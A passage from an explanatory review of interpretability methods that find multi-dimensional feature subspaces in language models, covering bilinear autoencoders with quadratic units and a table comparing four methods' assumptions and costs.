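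A group can represent more than one feature. In GPT-2, a single group responds to days, months, years and seasons, each in a different region of its six dimensions. Because the researcher fixes the maximum size of the groups, several small related features can share one.

### Quadratic units

Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, use a different kind of unit, continuing work described in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025). A standard latent measures how far a hidden state x extends in one direction. A quadratic unit adds up squared distances along several perpendicular directions v₁, v₂ and so on, each with a weight λ:

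z = λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

With two directions and both weights equal to 1, a point at angle θ on a circle of radius r gives

z = r² cos² θ + r² sin² θ = r²

The autoencoder is trained to rebuild the products of all pairs of coordinates in the hidden state x, instead of x itself. A unit responds equally to every day of the week because its output doesn't depend on the angle of x in the plane of v₁ and v₂. To find out which day is present, a researcher projects x onto v₁ and v₂. If one weight is negative, the unit can respond to one property in the absence of another. The drawback of squaring is that it makes x and −x indistinguishable.

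In the version designed for small subspaces, every unit combines directions from a shared list, with a limit on the total number of combinations. Training determines how many directions each unit gets. Dooms and colleagues trained such autoencoders on Qwen 3.5 0.8B and found that, for most units, five dimensions captured most of the structure. When they removed the limit, most units used many dimensions, so the small subspaces depend on the limit.

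One unit responds to "de" in names such as "Catherine de Medici" and places it between the "of" in "Joan of Arc" and unrelated uses of "de". Another arranges uses of "drug" among common addictions such as coffee, smoking and alcohol. The researchers picked these examples by hand and haven't yet tested whether changing the subspaces affects the model.

They also compared autoencoders trained with different sparsity penalties. Individual units agreed by only 15 to 50%, but the subspace the units covered together agreed by more than 90% when the penalties were similar. Bhalla and colleagues had found a similar pattern for standard latents. Quadratic units can represent a whole curve, but there is still more than one way to divide the space among them.

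### What do the methods require, and what have they found?

| Method | Number and size of subspaces | Can they overlap? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour distance | Set by merging, in steps of at least 32 dimensions | No | 2 to 8 hours per layer on one H100 chip |
| k-subspace clustering | Number set in advance, size estimated | Yes | A trained autoencoder and several fits per group |
| Grouped units | Number and maximum size set in advance | Yes | Training from scratch and less accurate reconstruction |
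| Quadratic units | Number set in advance, size learned | Yes | Training from scratch and loss of sign |

Allowing subspaces to overlap makes room for many more of them. Huang and Hahn's neighbour-distance method divides GPT-2's 768 dimensions into about a dozen perpendicular subspaces, while the grouped autoencoder fits 4,096 subspaces into the same space. The neighbour-distance method can't represent superposition between its subspaces because they are perpendicular, but each one can hold many features in superposition.

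Training the grouped units takes little time compared with running the language model. For Mistral 7B, collecting the hidden states took about 25 times as long as training on them.

It is harder to say whether these methods find anything that clustering latents misses. Only Huang and Hahn compare the two directly, and their subspaces for the previous token are clearly better than those from clustered latents. The rings that grouped units found were already known, and the more unusual findings, such as the group for grammatical person and the unit for "de", come from studies that didn't cluster latents that fire together in the same model. Dalili and Mahdavi compared their groups with individual latents or small sets chosen one latent at a time. Their test would be more informative if they first grouped the competing autoencoder's latents by Ising couplings, since a researcher looking for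 the months would then use all 12 latents together.
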